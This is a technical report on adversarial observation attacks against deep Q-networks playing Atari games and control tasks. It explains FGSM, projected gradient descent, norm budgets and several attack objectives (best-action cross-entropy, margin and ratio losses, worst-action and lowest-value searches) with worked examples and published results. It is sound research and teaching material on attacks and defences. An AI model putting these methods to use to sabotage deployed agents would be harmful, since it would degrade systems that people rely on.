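# Attack objectives against deep Q-networks: how small input changes are optimised to cause bad decisions

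## Deep Q-networks and attacks on what they observe

A deep Q-network is a neural network that controls an agent, most often the player in a video game. It estimates how much future reward each available action will lead to, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), from the company DeepMind, introduced the method and used the same network design to learn seven Atari 2600 games from the screen image and the game score.

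An attacker who can alter the image before it reaches a deep Q-network can often make the network pick a bad action, with a change too small for a person to notice. Huang, Papernot and colleagues say in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) that they were the first to study this for trained game-playing agents. They borrowed their technique from research on image classifiers. The technique needs an objective, which is a number computed from the network's output that the attacker pushes up or down. For an image classifier, the obvious objective is the error on the correct label. A Q-network has no correct label, and a wrong action is not always harmful, so attackers have several possible objectives.

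### From screen to action

The Atari emulator produces 60 colour frames per second, each 210 × 160 pixels. Most attacks target the 2015 version of the network, which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained on 49 games in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*. For each pixel, their preprocessing takes the brighter of its values in the current and previous frames, because the console draws some objects only on alternate frames. It then keeps only the luminance and shrinks the image to 84 × 84. The network receives the four most recent of these grey frames as one stack of 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers. Stacking the frames makes movement visible, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) explains. Huang and colleagues rescale the numbers to lie between 0 and 1, as does the sample code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). On that scale, one grey level of an 8-bit image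 is 1/255, or about 0.004.

Three convolutional layers and a layer of 512 units process the stack of frames. A final linear layer outputs one number per action (4 to 18 actions, depending on the game), so a single pass scores them all. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) changed the training method but kept the same architecture, so an attacker can use the same procedure on either kind of network.

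The numbers are Q-values, and their definition starts from the rewards r that the agent collects after time t. The discounted return is

R_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

up to the end of the game, where the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. In 2015 Mnih and colleagues used γ = 0.99 and let the network decide once every four frames. A reward a hundred decisions away, less than seven seconds of play, therefore counts for about 0.37 of its face value. The optimal Q-value Q*(s, a) is the largest discounted return that any way of playing could achieve on average after taking action a in state s. It obeys a recursion called the Bellman equation:

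Q*(s, a) = E[ r + γ·max_{a′} Q*(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state and E is the average over randomness in the environment. Training adjusts the network's weights to bring its estimate Q(s, a) closer to the right-hand side. After training, the weights stay fixed and the network takes the greedy action, a*(s) = argmax_a Q(s, a). The victim is a trained Q-network of this kind that an attacker targets.

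Q-values are estimates, and they are not in units of game score. Mnih and colleagues set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 during training, so a Q-network's estimates do not distinguish large rewards from small ones. Researchers therefore judge an attack by the undiscounted return, which is the total reward the victim collects in an episode. Huang and colleagues, for instance, average it over ten episodes.

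A plot of Q-values for the tennis-like game Pong in the 2015 paper shows why the choice of attack objective matters. While the ball is still on its way to the victim's paddle, all actions have values near 0.7, so by the network's estimates an attacker who changes the action gains almost nothing. A moment later, the value of "up" is still high but the value of "down" has dropped to −0.9, because pressing "down" now would lose the ball and the point. An attacker who makes the network choose "down" at that moment wins the point.

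### Changing the observation and nothing else

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five parts of a deep reinforcement learning system that an attacker can interfere with: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policy. An observation attack changes only the input the victim receives.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave the setting a formal statement. At each step the environment is in a true state s. The attacker shows the victim ν(s) in place of s, where ν(s) must come from a set B(s) of permitted alternatives. The victim takes the greedy action for ν(s). The environment then carries out that action and moves on from s, the true state. In Pong, the real ball stays on its course whatever the altered picture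 contains, and the victim's paddle moves in a way that would have suited some other picture. (In Atari the emulator's internal state is never visible. The attack literature writes s for the unaltered stack of frames and calls it the state, a harmless shortcut in most games.)

A three-state toy environment from the same paper shows that the attack does harm only through the victim's reliance on its observations. The policy that is best without an attacker earns no reward once the attacker swaps the observations around, while a policy that picks actions at random still earns some because it doesn't use the observations.

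Wu and colleagues use the partially observable Markov decision process to describe agents with a limited view. In this model, each state yields observations with fixed probabilities. Zhang and colleagues object that fixed probabilities cannot represent an attacker, who selects the permitted observation that is worst for the agent. This seems right for attacks, and this report uses their formulation.

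Their analysis assumes that ν depends only on the current state and does not change over time. Many attacks fit this assumption because the victim's weights are frozen, so a fixed procedure alters the same observation in the same way each time. A bad action leads to a different true state, where the attacker can act again, and the harm can build up over hundreds of steps. An attacker can in principle plan for this, because the most damaging ν against a fixed victim satisfies a Bellman equation. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) gives a method for searching for this ν under any limit on the size of the change. Attacking each observation as it arrives, without planning ahead, is simpler and more common.

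### Budgets and norms

Write δ for the change, so that the victim receives s + δ, and d for the number of entries in the input (28,224 for Atari). The budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make to one observation. It means nothing until someone says how to measure size, and three norms are in use:

- The ℓ∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞ = max_i |δ_i|, is the largest change to any single entry.
- The ℓ2 norm, ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ_i δ_i²), is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change.
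- The ℓ1 norm, ‖δ‖₁ = Σ_i |δ_i|, is the total amount of change over all entries.

An ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change every pixel slightly, while an ℓ1 budget permits drastic changes to a few pixels. To compare them fairly, Huang and colleagues set each budget to the norm of a change that moves every input entry by ε. For an input with d entries, this gives ε for ℓ∞, ε√d for ℓ2 and εd for ℓ1. The Atari input has √d = 168, so ε = 0.001 gives budgets of 0.001, 0.168 and about 28.2. The ℓ1 budget is then enough to turn 28 entries from black to white.

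In two Pong demonstrations, both attacks made the victim miss the ball. The ℓ∞ attack produced an input that becomes identical to the original when converted to an 8-bit image, while the ℓ1 attack drew a fake ball below the real one.

Zhang and colleagues use the ℓ∞ norm with ε = 1/255 in their Atari experiments, so B(s) contains every input that differs from s by at most one grey level in each entry.

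### The fast gradient sign method

Why should changes of one grey level matter at all? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, answered with a linear model. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, w·x = Σ_i w_i·x_i. Adding a change η raises it by Σ_i w_i·η_i. Under an ℓ∞ budget the attacker can set each η_i separately, anywhere between −ε and ε, and the term w_i·η_i is largest when η_i has the sign of w_i and the full size ε. The best change is therefore

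η = ε·sign(w),

and it raises the output by ε·Σ_i |w_i|. If the weights have average magnitude m and there are n of them, the gain is εmn. The permitted change per pixel stays the same as the image grows, but the gain rises in proportion to the number of pixels. With 28,224 entries and one grey level each, it comes to about 111 times the average weight.

Random noise has an expected effect of zero on the weighted sum, because the positive and negative terms cancel on average. When all n weights have the same magnitude m, random changes of ±ε typically shift the output by only εm√n, which for an Atari input is 1/168 of the shift produced by the chosen change.

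A neural network is not linear, but close to a given input its behaviour is roughly so. Let J be whatever number the attacker wants to increase. For small δ,

J(s + δ) ≈ J(s) + ∇_s J(s)·δ,

where ∇_s J(s) is the gradient of J with respect to the input pixels, and not the weights, which the attacker leaves alone. The gradient now stands where w stood, and the same argument gives

δ = ε·sign(∇_s J(s)).

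This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which requires one backward pass through the network. An attacker who wants to decrease J reverses the sign.

Huang and colleagues derive versions of the attack for the other norms from the same approximation. Under an ℓ2 limit, the attacker moves the input along the gradient, δ = ε√d·∇_s J / ‖∇_s J‖₂. Under an ℓ1 limit, the attacker ranks the input's entries by the size of their gradient and changes the top ones as much as possible until the total change reaches the limit.

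The linear step is exact for logistic regression. Goodfellow and colleagues used it on a logistic classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% errors, and at ε = 0.25 the error rate rose to 99%. They argued that common building blocks, such as rectified linear units, keep deep networks nearly linear too. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that claim and rejected it. A network of rectified linear units divides its input space into regions and is linear within each, but the original and altered images lay in different regions. The FGSM direction also crossed more boundaries between regions than a random direction did. The method works, but its derivation cannot fully explain why. It is safer to assume only that the gradient gives a good direction to start in, not that a full step of ε along it is the best available.

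### Projected gradient descent

The natural repair is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, proposed this for image classifiers as the "basic iterative method", and the general form goes by the name projected gradient descent, or PGD:

s⁰ = s,  s^{k+1} = Π[ s^k + α·sign(∇J(s^k)) ].

The step size α is usually smaller than ε. A single step with α = ε is FGSM. If a step goes outside the limit, the projection Π brings the result back inside. For the ℓ∞ norm, the projection clips each entry to within ε of its original value and to the valid pixel range. The method is called descent because the formula descends on −J.

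Kurakin and colleagues set the step size α to one grey level and took a few more steps than a pixel value needs to reach the limit of the budget. On the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, the repeated method fooled the classifier more often than the single step for budgets below 48 grey levels, and with finer changes to the image. They note that no method of this family is guaranteed to fool the classifier on a particular image.

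PGD can stop at a local maximum, where no small step improves the result even though a better point exists elsewhere. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how much this matters by starting PGD from 100,000 random points inside the permitted set for each of five test images. The runs ended at different points, but their final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They conjecture that an attacker using only gradients will not find much better maxima than PGD does, though they concede that isolated higher ones may exist. They tested only one J, the usual training loss of an image classifier, so whether the result carries over to the objectives used against Q-networks has to be tested.

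Iterative attacks also take more time. Ten steps need ten backward passes, all of which must finish within about 67 milliseconds if the network decides every four frames at sixty frames a second. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples*, suggest that single-step attacks may be the only feasible ones in reinforcement learning. This time limit does not apply in an emulator that pauses for the attacker, and Zhang and colleagues run PGD with 10 and 50 steps on Atari victims.

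### White-box and black-box access

FGSM and PGD both need the gradient, and the attacker must have the network to compute it directly. Yuan and colleagues call this white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows everything about the trained model, including its architecture and weights. In their black-box case, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs.

Huang and colleagues use "black-box" more loosely. Their attacker has access to the game, and so can train a substitute network, compute the gradient on it and apply the resulting change to the victim's input. In the easier variant, the attacker knows the victim's architecture and training algorithm but not its initial random weights. In the harder variant, the attacker doesn't know the training algorithm either. The attacks were weaker when the attacker knew less, but even the harder variant cut the return significantly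 in most games, and more so at larger budgets. Researchers comparing objectives usually assume white-box access, because a weak result then can't be due to a poor substitute.

### The general problem

All of this fits one statement. Given an observation s, the attacker looks for the δ that solves

maximise J(s + δ)  subject to  ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

with every entry of s + δ inside the valid pixel range. Mądry and colleagues put attacks on classifiers in this form, and it carries over to Q-networks without alteration. (One can also turn the problem round, as Yuan and colleagues do, and seek the smallest δ that changes the output.) FGSM and PGD are ways of solving it approximately. They leave open what J should be and which limit δ should respect, and those two choices are the subject from here on.

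The attacker wants the Q-network to choose a different action, but the greedy action stays constant under small changes to the input until it suddenly switches, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The objective J therefore has to be smoother, computed from the Q-values or from the softmax policy, which turns the Q-values into action probabilities.

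## From an image classifier's loss to a loss on Q-values

An image classifier gives each class a score, called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. The classifier's training loss on an image with correct label y is the cross-entropy, −log p_y, which is small when the correct label has a high probability. An attacker changes the image to increase this loss.

### The greedy action as the label

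A Q-network also produces scores, but its inputs have no correct labels. Huang and colleagues assumed that a trained victim plays well and used its greedy action a*(s) as the label. They note that people attacking image classifiers had already used the classifier's predicted class in the same way when they lacked the true label.

Because the greedy choice itself has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, Huang and colleagues computed the cross-entropy from the softmax policy,

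π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/T) / Σ_{a′} exp(Q(s, a′)/T),

at a temperature of T = 1. The attacker then maximises

J(s + δ) = −log π(a*(s) | s + δ).

Here a*(s) is the greedy action for the unaltered observation, and it stays fixed while the attacker varies δ. With this best-action objective, the attacker tries to lower the softmax probability of the victim's preferred action. Only the attacker's calculation uses the softmax, and the victim still takes its greedy action.

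Kos and Song independently arrived at the same loss at the same time in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies* (2017). They applied it to a Pong player whose network outputs action weights directly. Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin later used it against deep Q-networks in *Manipulating Neural Policies with Adversarial Observations*.

The gradient shows what the objective pushes on. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write it out for classifiers. With Q-values in place of logits and T = 1, their formula rearranges to

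∇J = Σ_{a ≠ a*} π(a | s)·[∇Q(s, a) − ∇Q(s, a*)].

Each bracket is the direction that raises the Q-value of action a fastest relative to that of the greedy action. The gradient is the sum of these directions, each weighted by the softmax probability of its action. A change that raises all Q-values equally contributes nothing, as it should, because it cannot change their ranking.

### A four-action example

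A small made-up example makes the objectives easier to compare. The victim has four actions and observes two inputs, u and v. The attacker may change each input by at most 0.1 in either direction (an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 0.1). The Q-values are exactly linear in the inputs, and the "rate" columns show how much each Q-value changes per unit of input.

| Action | Q-value | Rate for u | Rate for v | Softmax probability | Q-value after v rises by 0.1 |
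|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 20 | 0 | 0.436 | 5.0 |
| B | 4.9 | 20 | 8 | 0.395 | 5.7 |
| C | 4.0 | 20 | −12 | 0.161 | 2.8 |
| D | 1.0 | 20 | 20 | 0.008 | 3.0 |

The greedy action is A. Input u has the larger effect on A's Q-value, but it raises the other three just as fast, so ∂J/∂u = 0 and the attacker leaves it alone. For v,

∂J/∂v = 0.395·8 + 0.161·(−12) + 0.008·20 ≈ 1.39.

The sign is positive, so the fast gradient sign method raises v by the full 0.1. A's probability falls from 0.44 to 0.31, B now has the highest Q-value, and the victim takes B.

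The network computes the 5.7 in the last column from the altered input. The true state has not changed, and if the original Q-values are accurate, B is still worth 4.9 there. The attack then lowers the victim's expected return by 5.0 − 4.9 = 0.1, or 2% of what the state was worth. It does so little damage because the objective contains no term for the value of the replacement action, not because the gradient is poor. An attacker who searched v's whole range for A's lowest probability would also raise v, since A's probability at the other end of the range is 0.38.

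### What the transferred attack did to trained players

Huang and colleagues tested the objective on four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) and three training algorithms. For the deep Q-network, they used the smaller 2013 design with two convolutional layers and 256 hidden units. TRPO and A3C train a network to output action probabilities, so they need no added softmax. For each game and algorithm, the researchers trained five networks from different random starting weights and kept at most three, all scoring within 80% of the best. In some combinations, such as Seaquest with A3C, only one network met that threshold.

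They then ran the single-step attack on every observation under each of the three norms. With the ℓ∞ norm and ε = 0.001, about a quarter of a grey level, the attack cut the return by half or more in many cases. At equal ε, the ℓ1 attack reduced the return the most.

Every combination of game and algorithm was vulnerable, but the deep Q-networks were the most vulnerable, especially to the ℓ∞ attack on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The softmax probably doesn't explain this difference. It is part of the attack and plays no role in how a Q-network is trained or acts, so a badly fitting softmax should weaken the attack and make Q-networks look more robust than the others.

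Huang and colleagues tested transfer by using every other qualifying network for the same game in turn as the substitute. The ℓ1 attack lost the least effectiveness when transferred. For most games and algorithms, it worked nearly as well with the gradient of a substitute trained with a different algorithm as with the victim's own gradient.

Kos and Song found that random noise did much less damage than a gradient-based attack. They added uniform random noise to their Pong player's frames. Noise of up to 0.02 barely affected its play, and serious damage began at about 0.05. The attack succeeded at far lower levels, and they ran most of their tests at ε = 0.001. Hussenot and colleagues found the same contrast for a deep Q-network playing Space Invaders. Attacks limited to at most 0.1 grey levels halved its return, and attacks limited to at most 0.2 reduced it to the level of random play, while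 noise of the same size was much less effective.

These experiments show that tiny, deliberately chosen input changes ruin the play of trained agents. They give little evidence about whether the best-action objective is a good choice, because all of them used it and none tested an alternative that aims for harm.

### What the softmax does to the gradient

The softmax at T = 1 gives an action e ≈ 2.7 times the probability of another action whose Q-value is lower by 1. But the size of that gap depends on the scale of the rewards, which is arbitrary. Multiplying all rewards in a game by 100 multiplies the optimal Q-values by 100 and leaves the best way to play unchanged, but it makes the softmax policy almost as deterministic as the argmax it replaced.

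If the greedy action leads by a wide margin, every other action's probability is close to zero, and so is every term in the sum for ∇J. A small gradient does not in itself harm an attack that uses only signs, but rounding does. In 32-bit arithmetic, the greedy action's probability rounds to exactly 1 once its lead reaches about 17. The term that lowers the greedy action's Q-value then drops out of the calculation, and the attack only raises the Q-values of the other actions. At a lead of roughly 100, the other actions' probabilities round to zero too, which leaves the attacker with no direction to follow even if a damaging change exists.

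Defensive distillation, a defence for image classifiers, appeared to cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, traced much of this effect to the scale of the logits. The procedure trains a network with a softmax at a high temperature, such as T = 100, and then runs it at T = 1, which makes the logits far larger. The sum of their absolute values averaged 482, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network. For most images, the softmax therefore rounded every probability but one to zero, and the gradient became zero as well. Attacks computed from the logits instead succeeded on every image.

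Croce and Hein isolated the effect with a robustly trained classifier of small photographs. They divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, which leaves all its decisions unchanged, and ran 100 steps of projected gradient descent on the cross-entropy for each divisor. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was exactly zero and the attack had almost no effect. Division alone gave a lower and much more accurate estimate of the classifier's robustness. A Q-network with widely spaced Q-values could look robust to the best-action objective for the same reason.

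On Atari the opposite problem may be more common. Clipped rewards keep Q-values small, and in Pong all actions have nearly the same value for much of a rally. With six nearly equal Q-values, the softmax gives each action a probability of about 1/6. The gradient then raises the other five about equally, so some of the input change is wasted on actions that cannot overtake the greedy one within the budget.

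The attacker can choose the temperature freely, because the victim never uses it. A high T prevents saturation, and a low T concentrates the gradient on the strongest rival. Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, shows where the low end leads. Written out, the objective is

J = log Σ_{a′} exp(Q(s+δ, a′)/T) − Q(s+δ, a*)/T,

and as T falls it approaches

[max_{a′} Q(s+δ, a′) − Q(s+δ, a*)] / T.

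So at low temperature the attacker is approximately maximising the difference between the highest Q-value on the altered input and the Q-value of the original greedy action on that input. The error in this approximation is at most the logarithm of the number of actions, which is 2.9 for 18 actions. At T = 1 that can exceed the gaps between Q-values. While the original action still has the highest Q-value, the difference is zero, so in the low-temperature limit the attacker has no gradient to follow until the action has already changed.

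Rescaling the logits does not make every attack work. After Carlini and Wagner divided a distilled network's logits by the distillation temperature T, an iterative attack on the cross-entropy began to succeed, but the fast gradient sign method still failed, and they could not explain why.

### Margin losses

Leaving the greedy action out of the maximum restores the slope:

M(s + δ) = max_{a ≠ a*} Q(s + δ, a) − Q(s + δ, a*).

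M is negative while the victim keeps its original action and positive once it switches. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) calls this kind of function a margin loss. M contains no exponentials, so its gradient does not shrink when the original action's Q-value is far above the others.

The idea comes from Carlini and Wagner, who compared seven objectives for making a classifier choose a given target class with the smallest possible change. Two of them use the same margin, one computed from probabilities and the other from logits. On handwritten digits with randomly chosen targets, the probability version succeeded on 44% of images and the logit version on all of them. Cross-entropy, which uses the logarithm of a probability, also succeeded on every image, but its changes were about a quarter larger. Carlini and Wagner's explanation is that a logit changes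 almost linearly along the path from the original image to the altered one, while a probability stays flat and then rises sharply. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) gives the same reason for preferring objectives on logits.

Q-values replace logits, so the method carries over directly. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (2021) looks for the smallest change that makes the victim take a target action other than its greedy one. Carlini and Wagner's loss also has a confidence setting κ, and the search continues until the target action's Q-value exceeds all others by κ. Because κ is in units of Q-value, the same scale problem arises. Korkmaz's κ = 10 would be an enormous lead in Pong but perhaps a modest one for a network trained on raw scores.

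Croce and Hein removed the scale altogether by dividing the margin by another difference of scores. Write Q₁ and Q₃ for the highest and third-highest Q-values on the altered input. Their difference-of-logits-ratio loss, applied to a Q-network, is

DLR(s + δ) = M(s + δ) / (Q₁ − Q₃).

Adding a constant to every Q-value or multiplying them all by a positive number leaves the ratio unchanged, so it depends only on what the victim's decisions depend on. In the four-action example, the ratio starts at −0.1/1.0 = −0.1 and rises to 0.7/2.7 ≈ 0.26 when v goes up.

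Croce and Hein ran projected gradient descent with momentum on each loss against 43 image classifiers trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. The classifiers' average accuracy under attack was 54.8% with cross-entropy, 50.4% with the margin and 50.5% with the ratio, where lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The ratio was more consistent than the margin, which did up to 21% worse than the ratio on individual classifiers and never more than 5% better. The choice of loss hardly mattered for classifiers trained to resist ℓ2 attacks.

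So there is a good case for replacing the softmax when the aim is to change the greedy action. But a margin loss does not fix the weakness in the example, where all three losses raise v and make the victim take B. The gradient of M initially promotes the runner-up, which is the least harmful mistake by the victim's own estimate, so a better-behaved gradient can lead more reliably to a less harmful action.

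### Adding momentum

An attacker can also keep the objective and improve the search. In 2020 Korkmaz, in *Nesterov Momentum Adversarial Perturbations in the Deep Reinforcement Learning Domain*, proposed an iterative attack that carries over part of its previous direction at every step. With g_k for the gradient of J at the look-ahead point s^k + μ·m_k, the update is

m_{k+1} = μ·m_k + g_k / ‖g_k‖₁,  s^{k+1} = s^k + α·m_{k+1} / ‖m_{k+1}‖₂.

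The vector m accumulates past gradients, and the factor μ makes older ones fade. Dividing each gradient by its ℓ1 norm gives every step's gradient a similar weight, whether it was steep or nearly flat. This also offsets the shrinking caused by a saturated softmax, unless the gradient has rounded to zero. The attacker uses a look-ahead technique named after the mathematician Yurii Nesterov, first moving along the old direction and then using the gradient at that point to correct the direction. Every step has ℓ2 length α, so N steps move the input by an ℓ2 distance of at most Nα.

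With the cross-entropy on the greedy action as J, this is a momentum version of the best-action objective. The argument for momentum is that a network's small linear regions distort an accumulated gradient direction less than they distort a fresh gradient. Hussenot and colleagues found that a momentum attack beat a single-step attack against their Space Invaders agents, although the single step already did well.

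The gap was larger when the attack aimed for one particular action. A single step was enough to stop the victim from taking its preferred action, but not precise enough to make it take a chosen one. This makes sense geometrically, since a targeted attack has to move the input into the region for one specific action, while an untargeted attack can move it into the region for any other action. The difference matters for any objective that targets a specific bad action.

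### Where the analogy with classifiers breaks down

An image classifier's loss can be applied to Q-values with one substitution, but several of the conditions that make it sensible for classifiers do not hold for Q-networks.

**Source of the label.** An image's label is supplied by people and stays correct whatever the classifier predicts, whereas the greedy action used as the label here comes from the victim network itself. Huang and colleagues assume that the victim plays well, which is reasonable for a high-scoring network overall but not in every state. Where the greedy action is a mistake, an attack that changes it may help the victim. Hussenot and colleagues deliberately helped a deep Q-network by altering its observations to make it take the actions that Rainbow, a stronger Q-learning player, would choose. With changes of about 1.5 grey levels, its Space Invaders score rose almost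 to Rainbow's. The best scores came when more than 95% of its actions matched Rainbow's.

The usual accuracy measure for image classifiers counts all errors equally, so mistaking a cat for a dog is as wrong as mistaking it for a lorry. A Q-network's wrong actions differ in how much harm they do, and some do none. Pong offers six actions, but Kos and Song found that these have only three effects: up, down and stay. Half of the actions are duplicates, and an attack that swaps an action for its duplicate changes the network's output but not the game.

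Korkmaz (2021), in *Inaccuracy of State-Action Value Function For Non-Optimal Actions*, measured the effect of mild errors without changing the input, by making a network take the action it ranked second in a growing fraction of states. For an ordinarily trained network in the game BankHeist, the drop in score never exceeded 0.55 of the gap between its normal score and the lowest possible one, even when it took the second-ranked action in a large share of states. The drop was considerable, but limited given how often the network acted against its own estimate.

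Small losses add up, which helps to explain how an objective indifferent to cost can still halve a return. If Q* is exact, the total discounted loss is the average over attacked episodes of

Σ_t γ^t·[Q*(s_t, a*(s_t)) − Q*(s_t, a_t)],

where a_t is the action the victim actually takes. At γ = 0.99, a loss of 0.1 at every decision reaches 5.0, the full value of the state in the four-action example, after about 69 decisions. That is less than five seconds of play.

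An attack on a classifier succeeds on an image when it changes the prediction, and experimenters report the fraction of images for which this happens. The equivalent measure for a Q-network is the fraction of actions changed, but changing actions is only a means of reducing the return. The return can even rise when more actions change, as the Space Invaders player with Rainbow's choices shows. An objective that is very effective at changing actions can therefore reduce the return only moderately.

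Images in a classifier's test set are separate, so fooling the classifier on one has no effect on the next, but a game-playing agent's observations overlap. Each frame appears in four successive stacks, so an attacker who alters every stack afresh shows the victim several versions of the same frame. Hussenot and colleagues point out that this requires access to the victim's memory, and that the changes to an old frame may add up to more than the budget allows. They altered only the newest frame, and the attack remained effective.

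The overlap also reduces the attacker's computation. At ε = 0.001, Kos and Song computed a new change only at every tenth frame and reused it on the frames between, which worked as well as computing a new one for each frame. The attack was weak when they left the frames between unaltered. It became strong again when they altered frames only when the player's network estimated a high future reward. This attack altered about 120 frames per episode, while an attack at fixed intervals altered 125 and did much less harm.

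The victim's actions also affect what it observes next. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* proves that one-step attacks can therefore miss the strongest attack. In its illustration, a one-step attacker keeps the victim from taking its best action at each moment, while an attacker that plans ahead leads it step by step into a trap.

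## Objectives that aim for the worst action or the lowest value

A game state often has a worst action, whereas the usual accuracy measure for image classification treats all wrong labels as equally bad. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows an Atari frame in which the best action is to stay in place and shoot, which earns a bonus. The worst is to stay in place without shooting, which can get the player killed.

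In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017) define an attack as any change to the observation that makes the victim more likely to take the worst action, the one with the lowest Q-value in the current state. The attacker has only the network's estimates of these values, so Pattanaik and colleagues assume that training has brought the estimates close to the optimal Q-values. This assumption holds for Q-learning with a table of values and unlimited training time, but they concede that nobody has proved it in general for neural networks.

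### Searching with random samples

Their simpler attack needs no gradient. The victims learn by double Q-learning, which keeps a second copy of the network, the target network, to evaluate actions during training. To attack an observation s, the attacker goes through these steps:

1. Compute the greedy action's value in s with the target network and record it as the lowest value so far.
2. Add random noise, scaled by ε, to s. This gives a candidate observation.
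3. Run the Q-network on the candidate and note which action is greedy there.
4. Use the target network to find that action's value in the true state s.
5. If the value is lower than the lowest so far, store it along with the candidate.
6. After n candidates, show the victim the stored one.

Write a(s+δ) for the action the victim takes when it sees s + δ. The attacker is minimising

Q(s, a(s+δ))  subject to  ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

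by trial and error. This is the lowest-value objective.

In the four-action example, where the attacker can move the inputs u and v by up to 0.1, the victim switches from A to C once v falls by more than 0.083. In the true state, A is worth 5.0 and C is worth 4.0. One uniform sample in twelve lowers v enough to cause the switch, so ten samples find C about 58% of the time. But this example has only two inputs. On an Atari screen, where random noise is much weaker than a chosen change, a few samples would probably miss any worse action.

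### A gradient towards the worst action

For their second attack, Pattanaik and colleagues use the cross-entropy again, with the worst action as the label. Let a_w = argmin_a Q(s, a) be the action with the lowest Q-value on the unaltered observation. The attacker minimises

J_w(s + δ) = −log π(a_w | s + δ),

where π is the softmax policy. This is the worst-action objective. Huang and colleagues lower the probability of the greedy action, which need not raise the probability of the worst one.

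The paper includes a theorem that the minimum of J_w is the optimal attack. The proof is that the logarithm is an increasing function, so minimising −log π(a_w) maximises π(a_w). "Optimal" refers to the paper's own definition of an attack. The proof does not cover the return, or whether a victim that always takes its greedy action will ever take a_w.

At a temperature of 1, the direction that raises log π(a_w) fastest is

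−∇J_w = Σ_{a ≠ a_w} π(a | s + δ)·[∇Q(s + δ, a_w) − ∇Q(s + δ, a)].

The worst action appears in every bracket, so the attacker pushes its Q-value up relative to all the others, and mostly relative to the likely ones. This has a practical advantage over the best-action objective, whose gradient disappears when the greedy action leads by a wide margin. In that case the gradient here becomes the difference between the worst action's gradient and the greedy action's, which is generally not small. (The attacker should compute the logarithm directly from the Q-values, because a very small π(a_w) can round to zero.)

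The full attack uses this gradient of the worst-action objective only to choose a direction. The attacker computes it once at s, scales it to an ℓ2 length of 1, and tries several random distances along it. The attacker then applies the lowest-value objective, as in the sampling attack, and keeps the candidate whose action has the lowest value in the true state.

### Results on Cart-pole and Mountain Car

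Pattanaik and colleagues tested the attacks on double deep Q-learning in two small control problems. In Cart-pole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and in Mountain Car it drives a car with a weak engine up a hill. The gradient attack reduced the reward the most, followed by random sampling and then the attack by Huang and colleagues.

They also tried a version that took as many gradient steps as the other attacks took samples, then used the final input without checking the resulting action. It did worse than random sampling. The two best attacks were the only ones that check each candidate's value in the true state, so the checking may account for much of their success. The comparison with Huang and colleagues both changes the loss and adds the check, so it can't separate the two effects.

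A Q-learner that used smooth radial basis functions instead of a deep network resisted the attacks better. Pattanaik and colleagues suggest that the piecewise linear shape of deep networks lets a small input change cause a bad action.

### Harm in the true state and low scores on the altered input

The lowest-value objective minimises Q(s, a(s+δ)), the value in the true state s of the action that the victim chooses on the altered input s+δ. This value measures the harm. It is easy to confuse with Q(s+δ, a), the network's score for an action a on the altered input, which can fall without changing what the victim does.

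*Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) distinguishes the two in its notation by pairing the action chosen after the attack with the original state.

In the four-action example, lowering the input u by 0.1 reduces every Q-value by 2.0, so the highest drops from 5.0 to 3.0. This achieves the aim of an attacker who wants low Q-values on the altered input, but the victim still takes A and loses nothing.

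Zhang and colleagues found this mix-up in the attack that Pattanaik and colleagues designed for DDPG, a method for continuous actions such as motor torques. DDPG trains one network, the actor, to output the action π(s) and another, the critic, to estimate Q(s, a). Pattanaik and colleagues used the gradient

∇_s Q(s, π(s)) = ∂Q/∂s + (∂Q/∂π)·(∂π/∂s).

The first term describes how the critic's score changes with the picture, and only the second describes how the action changes. Zhang and colleagues dropped the first term by holding the critic's state input at the true state, and found the corrected attack more successful. The mistake affected only the search direction, because Pattanaik and colleagues still chose among the candidates by their value in the true state. Their attack on Q-networks avoids this problem because its gradient comes from the softmax probability of a fixed action.

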